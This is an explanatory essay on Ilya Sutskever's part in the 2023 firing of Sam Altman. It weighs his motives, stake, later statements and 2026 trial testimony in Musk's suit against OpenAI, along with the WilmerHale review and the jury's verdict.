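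Murati has become more open about her part in the firing. Fortune (2024) reports that she denied a New York Times report that she had complained to the board about Altman's management. In the Bloomberg interview of June 2026, she said that she had given the board feedback when it asked for it, and that she stood by what she had said. She did not think this contradicted her attempt to undo the firing, which she made when she saw that it might destroy the company.

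Murati's explanation is very close to Sutskever's own, and she reached that view before he did. Her example may well have influenced him. When she changed sides, the board lost its main witness and its chosen successor, and he would have found it hard to keep telling staff that the company could manage without Altman. This is an inference from the order of events, though. In the testimony that reporters quoted, he said he acted so that the company would survive, and he did not credit Murati with persuading him.

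### Personal appeals

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported in November 2023 that Sutskever changed his mind after intense discussions with employees and a conversation at OpenAI's offices with Greg Brockman's wife, Anna, who cried and pleaded with him.

The story is plausible because he and Brockman had been close. WIRED reports that Brockman described them as "joined at the hip" until the firing. Sutskever had helped remove Brockman from the board and then watched him resign. But the published parts of his deposition and the news reports of his trial testimony do not confirm the conversation. Even if it took place as described, his own explanation could still be true. He could have been swayed both by a friend in tears and by the news that hundreds of colleagues were about to leave, and he may not know which affected him more.

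### His shares in OpenAI

Sutskever owned a stake in OpenAI, and a collapse would have made it worth far less. In the deposition, Musk's lawyer asked whether he had been worried, on the Saturday after the firing, about losing it. "I was not concerned," Sutskever answered. The lawyer then asked what he had thought the stake was worth at the time. Sutskever's own lawyer instructed him not to give a figure, and he did not.

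At the trial he said his stake was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion in May 2026, according to Reuters. These amounts are a poor guide to what he stood to lose in 2023, because OpenAI had become much more valuable since then. The $7 billion was a little over 0.8 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit arm, which WIRED valued at $850 billion when he testified, but he may have held a different share in 2023. In the deposition he said that both the amount and the value of his interest had increased since he left OpenAI, though the exchange was confused and he may have meant only the value.

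His behaviour can't settle the question either. A director who cared only about the mission and a director who cared only about his shares would both have tried to stop OpenAI from collapsing. His earlier vote to fire Altman is only weak evidence that he put the mission first. The vote put his own money at risk, but he did not expect the staff to react strongly, so he probably saw little risk at the time.

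The later figures are more useful for judging Sutskever as a witness. By 2026 he had a stake of about $7 billion in OpenAI, which Musk was suing, and in his deposition he said the company was probably paying his legal fees. Musk's lawyers asked to treat him as a hostile witness because of the stake. The judge refused, but gave both sides extra freedom in questioning him. Sutskever had a clear interest in OpenAI's success, and an account in which he saved the company also reflects well on him. But he did not say only what would help OpenAI, since in the same hour of testimony he confirmed the memo's charges against Altman, who was running the company.

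## Did he take back his judgement of Altman?

Sutskever has not said publicly that he was wrong about Altman. He regretted taking part in the firing and later criticised how the board carried it out. In May 2024 he wrote that he was confident in OpenAI under Altman's leadership, the closest he has come to a retraction. At the trial two years later, he still defended his reasons for removing Altman.

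Sutskever could have regretted his conclusion that Altman was unfit to run OpenAI, the quick and secretive way the directors acted on it, or the resulting damage, which by Monday morning meant that OpenAI might lose most of its staff. He could have regretted the last two and still believed that Altman was unfit.

### The post of 20 November

In his post that Monday, Sutskever said he regretted his "participation in the board's actions". He did not say whether his reasons had been sound, and he did not mention Altman. He added that he had never intended to harm OpenAI, which suggests that he did not mainly regret his judgement of Altman.

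His post doesn't show that he still believed the charges, either. He was trying to calm a company in revolt, and repeating his accusations would have inflamed it. The wording best fits regret over the damage, but he could have written the same post if he had also stopped believing his memo.

### The farewell message

Sutskever then largely disappeared from public view. After reposting a message from OpenAI in December 2023, he shared nothing on X until May 2024, according to National Post (2024). Metz (2024), in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, says he wrote a blog post in late November about giving up his board seat and discussing his future at the company. That seems to be a mistake, because the words Metz quotes are Altman's, from the messages that Altman and Taylor sent to staff.

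At a press conference in March 2024, Altman said he loved Sutskever and hoped they would work together "for the rest of our careers". On 14 May, OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki would replace him as chief scientist.

Sutskever posted his own farewell, which Okay.ng, a small news site, quotes at length. He called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman and Murati, and now under Pachocki's "excellent research leadership". Computerworld's *OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever is leaving* pointed out that he had not always been so confident.

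Read literally, he took back much of his judgement in the message. Six months earlier he had thought Altman should be fired, and now he expected OpenAI to build safe AGI with Altman in charge. He may have meant it. OpenAI had a new board by then, and he expressed confidence in four people together, so he could have thought the others would make up for Altman's faults.

Sutskever's farewell post is weak evidence of what he thought of Altman. People who leave a company usually praise it, and Sutskever even praised the colleague whose promotion had reportedly angered him. He also still owned shares in OpenAI. That same month, the press revealed that departing employees could lose their equity if they did not sign exit agreements promising not to criticise the company. Even if Sutskever signed one, that promise would better explain a lack of criticism than his decision to praise Altman.

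### Safe Superintelligence

Later in 2024 Sutskever announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence. By August 2026 it had raised $7 billion and had offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

In his deposition, Sutskever gave a reason for starting Safe Superintelligence that had nothing to do with Altman. He said he had "a big new vision, and it felt more suitable for a new company", and described the company's purpose as "a new and different kind of research". A scientist with an unusual idea might well prefer to pursue it somewhere without products to ship, whoever is in charge. Starting such a similar rival could suggest that he doubted OpenAI would build safe AGI, but given the reason he stated, the company's name may not be a verdict on OpenAI.

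Piedmont Exedra reported that Sutskever told the jury the superalignment team had been doing "the most important work for the long term". OpenAI disbanded the team shortly after he left. So by the time he testified, he may have had less confidence in OpenAI's safety work than he had expressed in his farewell, but he did not say so in the testimony reporters quoted.

### What he said under oath

In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether the process that led to Altman's removal had been correct. Without answering yes or no, he said, "One thing I can say is that the process was rushed," and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters".

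WIRED reports that at the trial he repeated both criticisms and added a third, that the directors had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". In the passages reporters quoted, he did not explain what the advice was or what the directors would have done differently with better lawyers.

Some of this criticism applies to Sutskever himself. He was one of the four directors who voted, and he had kept his memo from Altman and failed to check most of its claims. He had been considering the decision for at least a year, so "rushed" presumably refers to the last few weeks, when the outside directors went from hearing complaints to dismissing Altman.

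Sutskever did not withdraw his case against Altman in any of these criticisms. According to WIRED, he also told the jury in 2026 that he had supported the firing because a company whose executives lack correct information is badly placed to achieve anything big. In his deposition, he had confirmed only that the memo's opening charge was his view at the time, but in court he explained why the charge mattered.

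When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether new facts had changed his view, he said no. This is weaker evidence that he stood by his judgement, because the question concerned only GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board. His answer doesn't show that he still endorsed everything in his 52-page memo.

Another exchange in the deposition suggests that his thinking had shifted in a different way. He said that "right now" he thought whoever ends up in charge of AGI will, with very few exceptions, be very good at handling power. Choosing that person would be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". He thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for "a saint" to get the job, and that it was worth trying.

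Sutskever may once have hoped to put AGI in the hands of someone wholly trustworthy, but here he sounds as if he has given up most of that hope. That doesn't make Altman any more honest, but it makes his faults a weaker reason to remove him, because a replacement would probably have similar ones. This remark is the best sign that Sutskever's judgement of Altman had softened, but it is about leaders in general, and he didn't apply it to Altman by name in the published pages.

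### His interests as a witness

Sutskever's sworn statements deserve more weight than his farewell because he could face penalties for lying under oath, and lawyers for both sides could challenge his answers. He still had reasons to favour one side or the other.

Sutskever runs a company that competes with OpenAI, so he might gain if the jury thought badly of Altman. His OpenAI shares gave him the opposite interest, and so did his legal fees if OpenAI was paying them. He said at the deposition that he wasn't sure who was paying and had received no bills, but guessed it was OpenAI "because I don't know who else it would be". He denied that anyone at OpenAI had told him to hire his lawyers, or that he had discussed the lawsuit with anyone there.

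Companies often pay former directors' legal costs, so it would not necessarily have been improper for OpenAI to pay Sutskever's. But if it did, he had a reason not to antagonise the company.

Sutskever had little friendship with Altman left to protect. In October 2025 he said he had last spoken to Altman perhaps ten months or a year earlier, and to Brockman about fifteen months earlier. A lawyer for OpenAI said, according to WIRED, that the three had tried to repair the relationship but that Sutskever had been estranged from both men since the firing. Resentment could have biased his account of Altman, though most of what he repeated in court was already in a memo he wrote before the falling-out.

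### The WilmerHale review

The law firm WilmerHale's review is the closest thing to an official judgement of the firing. Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, hired the firm on 8 December 2023. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people.

WilmerHale found that a "breakdown in trust" between the directors and Altman led to the firing. It concluded that the directors acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

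That phrase clears Altman of less than it may seem to, because a board can be entitled to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. WilmerHale found that this board had the authority to act. The summary contains no finding on whether Altman lied. WilmerHale also concluded that the 17 November announcement, which said Altman was "not consistently candid", had "accurately recounted" the board's decision and reasons, but that may mean only that the directors sincerely believed the charge.

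In its review, WilmerHale criticised the board's process more harshly than Sutskever did. It found that the directors had acted on an "abridged timeframe", without giving key stakeholders advance notice, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. It also found that they had expected the firing to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. This fits Sutskever's testimony that he expected no strong reaction from staff, but the firm interviewed him, so he may have been one source of that finding.

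Outsiders can't check how WilmerHale reached its conclusions. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that OpenAI had released no written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, but someone involved disputed his account. OpenAI had also already rehired Altman, so if the new board had found that his conduct required removal, it would have had to fire him again. Instead, the board declared its "full confidence" in him and Brockman and gave Altman back his board seat.

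Sutskever said in the deposition that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but that he had been "too removed from those procedures" to judge the integrity of the review.

### Nadella and Altman on the firing

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the jury that the way the directors fired Altman was "amateur city", and that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour they had alleged. The second complaint matters more because, if the directors had good evidence, they failed to explain it even to the company that had invested most in OpenAI.

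Nadella was hardly a neutral judge, since Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI. He acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 candidates for the board that would follow Altman's return, and had vetoed at least two. He called this input "suggestions". ABC7 News reports that he also denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said Microsoft had been trying to stabilise OpenAI. His testimony supports Sutskever's view that the board handled the firing badly, but the parts that reporters quoted include no first-hand knowledge of whether Altman had misled the directors.

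Altman criticised the board's handling too. ABC7 News reported that he insisted on his honesty, blamed "misunderstandings", and said he was not aware of some of the specific accusations against him. His complaint about the process was fair, because the directors voted without hearing his side. Misunderstandings could explain a single incident, such as the conversation about the safety board, but they are less convincing as an explanation for the whole dispute, because Sutskever, Murati and Toner each described repeated behaviour.

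### Which side his testimony helped

Sutskever's testimony helped Musk's case about Altman's character, but it also helped OpenAI's case about the history of its for-profit plan. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman from the company's leadership, so his lawyers had good reason to show that an OpenAI co-founder had found Altman dishonest. Axios reports that they used testimony from Sutskever, Murati and Toner against Altman when they cross-examined him the next day.

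The core of Musk's case, however, was that OpenAI's founders had broken a promise to keep it a nonprofit. Sutskever's testimony gave that claim little support. "I made no such promise," he testified, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (2026). He also said that OpenAI's mission was larger than its structure.

He also explained why the founders had wanted a for-profit company. In August 2017 an OpenAI system beat an elite human player at a video game, and the founders realised that further progress would need a far bigger computer. Donations had not brought in enough money. "If there's no funding, there is no big computer," he told the court. According to Piedmont Exedra, he said Musk did not object to a for-profit company, provided that Musk got control and more than half of the financial stake. The founders could not agree, and Musk left the board in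 early 2018.

Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI litigation, judged the testimony favourable to OpenAI. That seems right on the legal claims, because Sutskever's account dealt directly with the main thing Musk had to prove. But Sutskever could speak with certainty only about his own promises, and Musk's complaint was mainly about Altman and Brockman.

### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, a week after Sutskever testified, the jury rejected Musk's claims. The nine jurors reached a unanimous verdict in less than two hours, according to Michigan Public (2026). They found that Musk had sued after a three-year legal deadline had passed. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that this finding disposed of both claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury therefore did not have to decide whether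 Microsoft had aided a breach.

The verdict was advisory, so the final decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted it the same day and said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The verdict did not settle whether Altman had lied to his executives or whether the directors had been right to dismiss him. The jurors did not even rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. A ruling on the merits might still have left the questions about the firing open, because Musk was suing over the use of a charity's assets, and Altman's honesty mattered mostly to whether jurors should believe his testimony. The deadline also concerned events well before the firing. Musk sued in 2024, so for his claims to be too late, the three-year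 limit must have started running by 2021, about two years before Sutskever voted to fire Altman.
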